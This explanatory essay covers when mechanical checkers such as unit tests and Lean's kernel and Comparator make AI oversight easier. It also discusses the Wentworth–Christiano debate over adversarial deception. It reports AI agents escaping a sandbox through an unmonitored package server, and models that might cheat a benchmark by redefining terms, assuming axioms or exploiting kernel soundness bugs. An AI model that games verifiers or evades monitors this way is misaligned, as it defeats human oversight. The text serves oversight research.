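# Why AI oversight is easier where a machine can check the work

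## What is a mechanical verifier, and what does an overseer use it for?

Oversight of an AI system means finding out whether its work is what people wanted, and acting on the answer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar job for systems already in use, which is to monitor the system in context, detect failures, and intervene when necessary. A reviewer who finds a mistake but cannot refuse the work or stop the system is only observing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses "AI oversight" more narrowly, to mean that language models take over from people the job of evaluating and supervising other models.

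People do much of this work by reading, and the amount to read has grown quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generated half of Google's new code by early 2026. They use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. A mechanical verifier, or checker, is a program that accepts or rejects work by a fixed procedure, without judgement. It can narrow the gap because it can go through thousands of attempts in the time a person needs to read one. Whether such a program exists depends on the kind of work.

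### Three kinds of work

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical proofs in a formal language. The author states a theorem and supplies the steps of the proof. A small core of the program, called the kernel, then accepts the proof if every step follows by the rules of its logic and rejects it otherwise. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, and its users maintain Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems.

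A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Programmers collect such tests into a test suite, and code passes the suite if it passes every test. Writing a test requires only code that runs and some idea of the right answer, not formal logic.

The third kind of work is version control and system administration. A version control system, such as Git, keeps the history of changes to a set of files. Programmers working in parallel each open a branch, a separate line of changes, and later merge it into the common version or delete it. System administration means keeping an organisation's computers, accounts and databases running, for example by giving a new employee access or moving a database to a new format while customers are using it. *Work Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that work on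 files, applications and records, points out that outside events change these while the agent is working on them. So a customer table, unlike a proof, may change while somebody is checking it.

### What the overseer does with the answer

An overseer can use a verifier's verdict of "accept" or "reject" to reward an attempt in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts with a high reward become more likely. When a program does the grading, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe the two usual checks. If the correct answer is already known, the verifier checks whether the model's answer matches it. If the task is to write a program, the verifier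 runs the program on a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it, and nobody has to read the attempts.

An overseer can also use the same verdict to decide whether to accept a finished piece of work. For example, a mathematician may use it to decide whether to rely on a proof, and a company to decide whether to release new code to its customers. Because there is only one piece of work to judge, a person can still review it after the verifier has passed it, which is hardly possible for the many attempts in a training run.

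An overseer also has to decide how far to trust the system, and so whether to check everything it produces, check a sample, or let it act without asking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort of checking an output of size E as at least c × E, where the constant c depends on how much the person trusts the agent. For a perfectly trusted agent, c would fall towards zero, but working out how much trust an agent deserves takes experience, and the amount needed also grows with E. Companies already make such decisions when they set permissions for their AI systems, and Chan and colleagues propose tracking permission lists, among other things.

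Trusting a system means relying on work that no verifier has checked yet, so past verdicts support trust only as far as that work resembles what was checked before. A thousand accepted proofs are good evidence about the system's next proof, but much weaker evidence about what it will do with a customer table.

### False acceptance, false rejection and the specification gap

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) represents a verifier as a function v(x, y) that returns 1 to accept an output and 0 to reject it. Here x is the specification, the written statement of what counts as correct, and y is the output being checked. In a proof assistant, x is the statement of the theorem and y is the proof.

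Such a function can pass work that is wrong, which is called a false acceptance. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a program that should tell whether a whole number is prime but is tested only on the number 3. A program that answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to everything else passes, although it gets 5 wrong. The function can also fail work that is right, which is called a false rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) mentions a checker that compares answers character by character. If the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", the checker may mark the answer wrong.

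Measuring these errors requires two rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. A verifier can do well on one and badly on the other. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based verifier produced no false acceptances and 10.4 per cent false rejections on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Someone who looked only at the answers it accepted would miss the false rejections.

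Wilf and colleagues call a verifier "sound" if it never falsely accepts and "complete" if it never falsely rejects. They add that no general-purpose analysis of programs in an ordinary programming language can be both, which follows from a theorem H. G. Rice published in 1953. Designers of program verifiers usually give up completeness, so their verifiers may reject a correct program until its author adds hints to help with the proof.

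Soundness in this sense is relative to the specification, which may itself be wrong. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a seemingly simple request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. One reading keeps a single copy of each number, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another removes every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 4]. If the specification follows the first reading but the user meant the second, a verifier that works as designed will accept programs the user doesn't want.

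The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls it the "intent-specification gap". *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "specification adequacy" to mean whether the conditions for acceptance capture the intended task. The survey distinguishes this issue from checks that fail because the computers running them failed, and from models that interfere with the checking mechanism.

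A false acceptance can therefore happen in two ways. The output may violate the specification without the verifier detecting it, or it may satisfy a specification that does not match what people wanted. With tests, the two can be hard to tell apart. If the specification is "tell whether the number is prime", then the single test checked too little of it. But Lahiri counts tests as partial specifications, and on that view the prime-number program met a specification that was incomplete. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. A stronger checker helps only with the first kind of false acceptance because, as Lahiri argues, only the user can tell whether a specification is right.

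### Removing duplicates, three times

Lahiri's request makes a convenient test case because it turns up in all three kinds of work. Take first the version for a proof assistant, and settle on the reading that keeps one copy of each item. Mathlib contains a function for this, `dedup`, and LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.List.Dedup* lists the theorems that Lean has checked about it. Two of them together make a reasonable specification:

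- an item is in `dedup l` if and only if it is in the original list `l`;
- `dedup l` contains no item twice.

These theorems hold for every list, provided there is a way to decide whether two items are equal. Nobody needs to test the function on examples to find out whether it loses an item or leaves a repeat.

The two theorems don't specify the order of the result. Lean users ran into this in a discussion of names for list functions, Rodriguez's *name for `erase_dup`* (2022). According to the documentation, the function (then called `erase_dup`) kept the first occurrence of each item. Lean does not check this description, because it is written in English. One participant pointed out that the documentation's own example turned [1, 0, 2, 2, 1] into [0, 2, 1], whereas keeping first occurrences would give [1, 0, 2]. Another explained that the function works from right to left. All six orderings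 of 0, 1 and 2 have the same members as the original list and no repeats, so the two theorems could not have exposed the mistake.

Whether this matters depends on what the list is for. If it is a queue of customers waiting for refunds, and one of them applied twice, keeping the last entry instead of the first moves that customer back in the queue.

Suppose a programmer writes such a function in an everyday programming language and tests it on ten lists. The tests show only what the function does with those ten. If equal items are always next to each other in the test lists, as in [1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3], a function that removes only neighbouring repeats will pass all ten tests but still turn [2, 2, 3, 3, 2] into [2, 3, 2]. This is an easy mistake to make, since functions that remove only neighbouring repeats are in common use. The Unix command `uniq` is one, and the discussion Rodriguez started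 was about naming another. An eleventh list with its repeats further apart would have caught the error, but the programmer has to think of it.

The tests can also specify the order of the output, which the two theorems left open. A test that expects [1, 0, 2] from the list [1, 0, 2, 2, 1] fixes the order for that list and would have shown that the function and its documentation disagreed. But if the user does not care about order, the same test can falsely reject a function that does everything the user wanted.

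In the third version, a company might ask an AI agent to "remove the duplicates from our customer table." The table is live, and two of its rows have the same name. In the first two versions, a duplicate was an item equal to another item. Here it is a second row for the same person, whose details may differ between the rows, and two different people may have matching rows.

A program can still find rows that are identical in every field. After the job, it can confirm that each remaining order belongs to a customer who is still in the table. If someone sets a rule, for instance that rows with the same name and date of birth belong together, a program can check that the agent always followed it.

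A rule that merges hospital records with the same name and birthday risks joining strangers. *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018) describes a health system in Houston with 2,488 records under the name Maria Garcia, of which 231 shared a date of birth. Some were probably duplicates, but the records did not show how many or which. Undark's *Why Is it So Hard to Match Patients With Their Medical Records?* (2019) reports that the same organisation, Harris Health, counted almost 70,000 cases in which at least two patients had the same full name and birthday. Also requiring the same address would miss duplicate records for people who have moved.

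Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, call these errors false matches and missed matches. To count a matching program's errors, they compared its results with human judgments. Two reviewers examined the complete data for each of 62,000 pairs of records, and a third decided the 3.9 per cent of pairs, about 2,400, on which they disagreed. Even these judgments are careful human opinions about whether two records belong to the same person, and a company would need a similar set before it could check its merged table mechanically.

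Sometimes the only way to get the missing fact is to ask. Harris Health's *Verifying Patient Identification* requires staff to ask every patient for their name and date of birth every time. When two patients share both, staff use further details such as the medical record number. A company can likewise write to its two Maria Garcias to ask for the missing fact.

The agent would then know whether to merge the two rows, but perhaps not whether it may delete either of them. The accounts department may need the older row for an unpaid invoice, or another system may look the customer up by the number the merge would remove. A customer may also place an order while the agent is working, after the program has counted the rows.

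## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

An overseer gains most from a check that takes far less work than the job itself. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats this as a condition of scalable oversight, the family of methods that help people supervise work too hard or too plentiful for them to judge unaided. The condition doesn't always hold. For example, before a company merges two records named Maria Garcia, it may have to write letters to find out whether they belong to the same person. If an agent has already merged the records, the company has to write the same letters to check the result, so checking saves almost no work. Computer scientists have long studied when the condition holds, and they usually start with puzzles.

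### Sudoku and the class NP

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with digits printed in some of its cells. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A program can easily check a finished grid by comparing it with the printed digits and checking the 27 rows, columns and boxes. If 50 cells are empty, a program that solves the puzzle by trying every filling has 9^50 possibilities to try, a number with 48 digits.

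Real solvers are much more efficient than that, and a phone can solve a newspaper sudoku instantly. The difference between checking and solving shows in larger grids, such as 16 by 16 or 25 by 25 cells. The work of checking grows slowly with the size of the grid, but the work of solving the hardest grids grows extremely fast with every known method.

Two classes of yes-or-no problems make this precise. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a witness that a program can check in polynomial time. A witness is a finite object, here a filled-in grid, that settles a claim once checked. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists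 believe that NP also contains problems outside P, whose answers are easy to check but hard to find.

The definition of NP requires short, checkable witnesses only for "yes" answers. For example, a reader can prove that a newspaper's puzzle has a second solution by sending one in. To be sure that there is no second solution, the newspaper has to search through the possibilities or find an argument that rules them all out, and for large grids nobody knows a kind of witness that would always be short.

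The definition of NP also includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who appeal to NP have shown only that checking is easier among problems where checking is easy. One of his readers replied that the belief that P and NP differ is more informative than this, because it implies that some problems are easy to check even though no method solves them quickly. That is a substantive claim about those problems, but it doesn't show how much of the work people want from AI resembles them.

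### Two primes, and programs that halt

Some things are easier to make than to recognise. Multiplying the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633 takes a moment on paper. Someone given only 8,633 can check whether it is the product of two primes by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will find a factor at the 24th prime, 89. This is tedious with small numbers. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) calls it practically impossible to recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product.

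Cook uses the example to show how easy checking can be, since anyone given the two primes can confirm in a split second that they multiply to the right product. A reader of Wentworth's post used almost the same example to show how hard checking can be, but in that version the checker gets only the product. The effort of checking therefore depends on what the producer hands over along with the work.

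Wentworth gives a more extreme example, which involves programs. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it stops after finitely many steps. A single line that prints "hello" will do. But no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program halts. Alan Turing proved a version of this in 1936. If such a program, D, existed, someone could write a program, P, that runs D on P's own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts. P would loop forever if D returned "halts" and stop if D returned "runs forever", so D would be wrong about P.

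Several readers thought the comparison uneven. The writer chooses one convenient program, while D has to judge every program. If D only had to judge programs without loops or recursive calls, it could return "halts" every time and be right. The writer also supplies no argument that the program halts, whereas a checker in NP receives a witness. These are fair criticisms of the example as theory, but an overseer of an AI system is often in D's position, because the system chooses what to submit and the overseer has to judge whatever it receives.

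### "Some" claims and "every" claims

Suppose a program can always finish a check R(a, w), where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. Logicians write the claim that some w passes the check as ∃w R(a, w) and call it Σ1 ("sigma one"). They write the claim that every w passes as ∀w R(a, w) and call it Π1 ("pi one"). Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that the letters come from an older notation that wrote "some" as a sum and "every" as a product. The 1 means that the claim has a single unbounded block of "some" or of "every".

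For halting, a is a program, w is a number of steps, and R checks whether the program has stopped within that many steps. If the program stops after 4,000 steps, anyone can confirm this by running it for 4,000 steps. Running it can't confirm that it never stops, because that claim covers every number of steps, and a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next one.

| Claim | Kind | What a single object can do |
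|---|---|---|
| This program halts | Σ1 | A finished run proves it true |
| This statement has a proof | Σ1 | A proof proves it true |
| This program never halts | Π1 | A finished run proves it false |
| This program never breaks its safety rule | Π1 | One input that makes it break the rule proves it false |

One witness is enough to establish a true Σ1 claim. Checking a finite list of cases can't establish a true Π1 claim, because the next case may fail, so it needs a proof that covers all the cases. Σ1 is also a looser standard than NP, because the check only has to finish eventually rather than quickly. A witness may therefore be far too long for anyone to use.

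### Why a better proposer does not settle the "every" claims

Kang and Kim apply this distinction to systems in which an AI model proposes candidates and a program checks each one. Examples are AIs that search for proofs in Lean and AIs that search for exploits, which are programs or inputs that make a system do something it must never do. The mathematician wants it to be true that a statement has a proof, which is a Σ1 claim, and a single proof establishes it. The owner of a computer system wants it to be true that no input ever makes the system do such a thing, which is a Π1 claim, and each test the system passes settles only one instance of it. An attacker wants the owner's claim to be false, and a single exploit is enough to show that it is.

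It is tempting to think that a good enough proposer would close this gap. If a model trained on every known exploit searches a system and finds nothing, perhaps there is nothing to find. Kang and Kim prove that this does not follow. In their Proposition 1, the proposer is any program that produces a series of candidates for each problem, and a rule fixes how many of them the system may try. The system returns "yes" as soon as a candidate passes the check and "no" if all of them fail. They show that:

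- a "yes" is always right, because some candidate did pass;
- if no program can sort all the problems correctly into those with an answer and those without, the system returns a wrong "no" on infinitely many problems;
- with no limit on the number of tries, and a proposer that eventually reaches every candidate, the system finds an answer wherever one exists and runs forever where none does.

The system must give wrong "no" answers to infinitely many problems. If there were only finitely many, say 5,000, a table of those problems could correct the system's answer on each. The system with its table would then sort every problem correctly, which the assumption rules out. This proof doesn't depend on how the proposer picks its candidates, so it covers a model trained on every proof ever written as well as one that tries all candidates in order.

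A better proposer finds more of the existing answers in the same number of tries. In mathematics, that is most of what people want, because a failed search uses up only computing time. In security, it is less reassuring, because after a search finds nothing, the owner keeps relying on a system that may still have flaws.

The proposition does not measure how often this goes wrong in practice. Infinitely many problems can still be a tiny share of all problems, and they may include few programs that anyone would write. Real computers also have finite memory, so Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to them, as Kang and Kim acknowledge. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and checking every state it can reach would amount to a proof. But 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits.

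The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. For example, a program that manages an account might be required never to let the balance fall below zero. The balance starts at zero, and every step either adds money or takes out at most what is there. "The balance is zero or more" is then an invariant, and three short checks of the code cover every possible series of payments, however long.

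Such a proof is a witness, so an owner who receives it with the program can check one finite object instead of examining every input. Finding the proof may still be hard, and some safe programs have no proof in a given theory. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true assertions about a program with checking assertions that someone supplies. They prove a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks and make precise the common belief that finding is harder.

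A proof also leaves some risk, which Kang and Kim locate in the proof checker, the consistency of the theory, the definitions, and the match between the mathematical model and the real machine. Putting the program in a sandbox, a closed environment with a monitor that blocks forbidden steps, only replaces one claim about every case with another, that every way out passes the monitor. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left such an environment through the server that supplied its software packages, a path the monitor did not cover.

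### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

An AI system could exploit all this to get its work accepted, and Wentworth debated that danger with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, in the comments under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Christiano argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to an order for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives measures 6.0000001 inches, the customer needs a very precise instrument to check it, and perhaps a definition of "tall", but can also just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, an overseer can ask for a different program if it is unclear whether the first one halts, as with a program that halts only if it finds a contradiction in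 arithmetic.

Wentworth thought this would work for borderline cases but not against an adversary. Someone who wants to deceive the overseer will look for work that only seems clear, and the overseer will see no reason to send it back. He also thought the everyday examples make checking look easier than it is, because nobody expects the check to be complete. He wrote that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if they faced a death sentence for missing an error.

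Christiano replied that under the same threat nobody would be competent to write papers either. He argued that people need only a meaningful probability of catching fraud to delegate work to AI. He granted that an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while the defender has to look everywhere. But the defender can have an AI search for flaws. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but he thinks it is quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. If the reasoning behind the claim is too hard to follow, whoever made it can demonstrate the flaw by carrying out the attack.

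Christiano asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. The entries he had seen in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, didn't qualify because laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once it was explained. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano replied that one can look for less extreme cases, in which confirming a flaw takes an hour, ten hours or a hundred.

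After Christiano left the discussion, another reader could not see how repeatedly asking an AI to find a flaw, and then fixing it, would ever give programmers a reason to believe that their code does exactly what they want. Each confirmed flaw proves that the code has a flaw (a Σ1 claim), but the programmers want to know that it has none (a Π1 claim).

A search that finds no flaw doesn't prove that there is none, but it can still be strong evidence, depending on how much the searcher misses. Suppose that half of all programs contain a flaw, and that an AI critic finds a flaw in nine out of ten of the flawed ones. If it finds nothing in a program, the chance that the program is flawed drops to one in eleven. That may be low enough for an internal report, but it is too high for a system that attackers will probe for years. Running the same critic again adds little if it overlooks the same flaws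 each time.

The programmers would also have to know that the critic finds nine out of ten flaws. They can plant flaws and count how many it reports, but a flaw an adversary hides may look nothing like the planted ones. If they can't trust the critic either, it may not report every flaw it finds.

Christiano's advice to send unclear work back does better against this difficulty if the overseer is strict and accepts only work in a form that makes flaws easy to rule out. One reader gave the example of websites that don't let users enter HTML, the code of web pages, because harmless HTML is hard to tell from harmful HTML. They accept a simpler notation such as Markdown, which leaves much less room for harm. Demanding a safety proof with every program is a stricter version of this policy. Such policies reject a lot of acceptable work, and for many jobs nobody has found a form that makes checking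 easy.

How much this matters depends on the work. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), accepts that checking is not always easier and gives the example of encryption, which is much easier to apply than to break. But he holds that checking is easier for academic research, including alignment research, the work that Christiano and Wentworth most wanted to know about.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that this one belief explains most of the difference between his and Christiano's views on AI. As evidence, he pointed to the things in his house. He expects that most of them are worse than they need to be in ways buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to improve them. Readers objected that "easier than producing" does not mean "easy". A person can tell that a bottle holds water without knowing how to make one, even if something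 else is wrong with it. Some also said the post misdescribed Christiano's views.

In the comments, Wentworth gave a version of his argument that does not depend on whether checking is easier than producing overall. He said that if people's survival depends on a system having some property, and they cannot check for that property, then they cannot delegate the job of making the system safe. One of his candidates for such a property is the absence of strategic deception. Another researcher replied that "strategic deception" covers many features, some of which people can check, so partial checks still provide evidence about the danger. Neither settled how much evidence would be enough.

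### Why a check can be hard

Checks can be hard for different reasons, and what helps with one may not help with another. Some take a lot of work. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) counts web search as easy to check, because a person who doubts that a link is real can click on it. Wentworth gives a much harder example, a biology paper that reports how a protein affects inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of bad statistics or invented data, but somebody may have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the result is right. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, in which Wei proposes a "law" linking AI's progress on a task to how easily people can check it, notes that an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. Money and AI assistants can make such checks easier.

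Spending more money does not help much when the check is slow. A forecast of the economy five years from now costs almost nothing to check, but only once the five years have passed. That may be soon enough to decide whether to trust the forecaster in future, but it is too late to provide a reward for a training run today.

Other checks are subjective because they depend on a person's own standard, which that person may not be able to state. Wentworth asks which refrigerator would be best for him by his own long-term values. He says he could not verify even a mathematical proof from an AI that it was a certain model, because he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. *benchmarking real work* separates this problem, where the goal itself is unclear, from another that people also call "fuzzy", where the goal is clear but it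 is hard to find out whether anyone has achieved it.

Even when a goal is clear, checking whether it was met may depend on facts the checker doesn't have. Wentworth imagines a company in which 100 workers each contribute one part to a product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, a worker who built one of the connectors can't tell from the failure whether that connector was good, despite knowing exactly what a good connector is. A faster or cleverer checker wouldn't help until someone supplied the missing fact.

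A check can also be too dangerous to carry out. For example, the only sure way to learn how an AI would behave with great power might be to give it that power. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* discusses this among other difficulties with testing.

Several of these reasons can apply to one job. For example, whether an agent has merged a customer table well depends both on hidden facts and on whether the company would rather keep a duplicate than risk combining two different customers' records.

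## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

A formal proof contains everything its checker needs. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and nobody has to recheck the argument. But the kernel can't establish that the formal statement says what people intended.

### How Lean accepts a theorem

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first writes the statement in Lean's language: for all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. Lean uses the definition of "even" in Mathlib, where a number a is even if there is some r with a = r + r.

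The author then supplies a proof term, an expression that contains the whole argument and is written in the same language as the statement. Here the term is a function that takes an r with a = r + r and an s with b = s + s. It returns r + s, together with a derivation that a + b equals (r + s) + (r + s). The kernel checks that the function returns what the statement requires for every a and b. If the function returned r + r instead of r + s, the derivation would fail and the kernel would reject the proof.

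Most people use tactics instead of writing proof terms by hand. Tactics are commands that search for a term or build one piece by piece. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody needs to trust a tactic, however complicated it is, because the kernel checks the term it produces. A faulty tactic can waste the author's time, but it doesn't create a false theorem.

Lean also lets authors leave gaps. An author who writes `sorry` in place of a proof gets a warning, and Lean treats the missing step as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that a later theorem relying on that step gets the same blue tick marks in the editor as a finished theorem. The author should therefore print the axioms the theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs use at most three, all standard in Lean's logic. If the list includes `sorryAx`, a step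 is missing.

These checks assume an honest author. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, and that code could tamper with the check. The guide therefore separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends a separate program called Comparator. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program's documentation, the check works like this:

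1. Someone the overseer trusts writes a challenge file with the statement and a gap where the proof should go. The prover submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
2. Comparator processes both files in a sandbox and exports the results as plain data.
3. It compares the two statements and every definition they use, and rejects the solution if anything differs.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
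5. It replays the whole solution through the kernel from the beginning. It can also run the solution through nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language.

### Why the prover's honesty and competence don't matter

The kernel's verdict depends on the statement, the proof term and the rules of the logic, not on who wrote the term or how they found it. The same proof gets the same verdict whether a model found it by luck or a mathematician wrote it and understands every step.

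*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove a Lean statement of each problem. It works in a closed environment where it can change anything, including its own copies of Lean and Mathlib. These changes don't help it cheat, because only the text of its submission leaves the environment, and Comparator checks that text elsewhere with a clean copy of Lean.

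If a model proves an easier statement, or redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial, its proof fails the comparison with the trusted file. If it assumes the result as an axiom, the axiom check catches it. If it switches off the kernel in its own file, the replay still runs the kernel. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of the problems and the other four models solved none. The testers didn't have to read failed attempts or judge whether a model was falsely claiming success.

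The protection covers only what the challenge file fixes. Some challenges leave a definition for the prover to fill in, and Comparator's documentation warns that provers can abuse this. In its example, the challenge is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is true. The prover has to define an "answer" and prove that the hypothesis holds if and only if the answer does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a prover can define it as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove in one line that the hypothesis holds if and only if it holds. This passes every check, so a person or another program has to look at the answer too.

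### What must still be trusted

An overseer who uses Comparator still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel that implements it, Comparator, the sandbox, and the statement in the challenge file.

The logic has to be consistent, because an inconsistent logic can prove any statement, including false ones. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. Mathematicians already take the same kind of risk when they rely on ordinary set theory, so formal proofs add little to it.

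The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. It should reject every invalid proof, but in 2026 several people used AI to find invalid proofs that it accepted. Logicians call this kind of failure a soundness bug. It is serious because the kernel could then accept a proof of "False", from which any other statement follows.

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July and noted that the bug didn't affect people who used Comparator. Six days later, the developers fixed another bug that did affect Comparator users, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

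That second bug was discovered through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving a whole number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted disproof on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour. The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug already fixed in a newer version.

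In September the developers fixed three more soundness bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that all three require deliberately constructed input. An author who is just trying to prove a theorem would not run into them, so they give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. They matter more for proofs from an AI that may be looking for flaws in the checker, for instance because its training rewarded any proof the kernel accepted.

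Several independent kernels make such an attack harder, since a false proof has to get past all of them. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn among others, and anyone can submit a new kernel to a public website. But kernels can share mistakes. The mistake behind the Collatz disproof was also in lean4lean, because its developer had carried over that part of the official kernel. A false proof based on one of the September bugs got past nanoda, though probably not lean4lean.

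Another approach is to prove the checker correct. Carneiro is doing this in Lean itself in *Lean4Lean*, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug. Formal proofs are also easier to recheck than refereed ones. After a kernel is repaired, anyone can run all the old proofs through it again, but it would be impractical for referees to reread everything they approved over the past fifty years.

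### One question, several formal statements

Even a perfect kernel guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved. Adamczewski and Bloom mention Erdős problem 741, part of which uses the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. As one counts further, that share may settle on a value or keep swinging between a higher and a lower one. An AI system disproved the version in which the share has to settle and proved the version that uses the higher value. The version with the lower value is still open. A kernel can check the proof of each result, but not which result answers Erdős's question.

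Small changes in word order can matter as much. "Every lock has a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "there is a key that opens every lock". *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference in a project on evenly spaced numbers. The original paper stated that one constant works in all cases, but the Lean statement allowed a different constant for each case. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a similar slip in Flyspeck, a large and careful project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres.

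Sometimes a formalised theorem deliberately covers less than its name suggests. In 1966 Lennart Carleson proved that the Fourier series (a sum of simple waves) of a square-integrable periodic function converges to the function at almost every point. In *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026) formalised a "classical Carleson" theorem that covers only continuous functions, a smaller class than Carleson's. They state this openly, but someone who read only the name would think that Lean had checked more than it has.

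Kallel and El Louadi separate three layers that people run together when they call a proof "verified":

- derivational validity, whether the proof follows the rules of the logic;
- representational fidelity, whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what the informal question meant;
- epistemic significance, whether the result is new and worth knowing.

The proof checker's kernel establishes only that the proof follows from the axioms by the rules of the formal system. Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and the mathematical community works out over time whether the result is significant.

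### How much is left for people to read

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proofs, can skip them and read only the statements, which are about a quarter of one per cent of the material. The statement of the most disputed result is 223 lines long.

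Those few lines can still be hard to read. Across the twelve statement files, Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 local definitions, terms that the files define for themselves instead of taking them from Mathlib. Many people have read, used and corrected the definitions in Mathlib. A local definition has no such history, so the reader has to compare it with the standard meaning. The results differ a great deal in how many they need:

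| Result | Size of the statement file | Local definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a non-sofic group | 1,117 bytes | 3 |
| Counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture | 7,483 bytes | 22 |
| Hardness of the closest vector problem | 10,839 bytes | 40 |

The closest vector problem is to find the point of a grid nearest to a given point, and some cryptography depends on this being hard. OpenAI's file defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the class NP. If those definitions didn't match the standard ones, the theorem would still be true, but it might not be about hardness in the usual sense.

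The number 218 is a rough measure of the work. It counts a trivial definition the same as a difficult one, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge. Some local definitions are also unavoidable, because Mathlib doesn't cover all of mathematics.

OpenAI's records list the files' review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI reviewed them. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no human expert had checked the statements for fidelity, though they add that the label doesn't prove that nobody read them.

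### Why a check of meaning ends in a judgement

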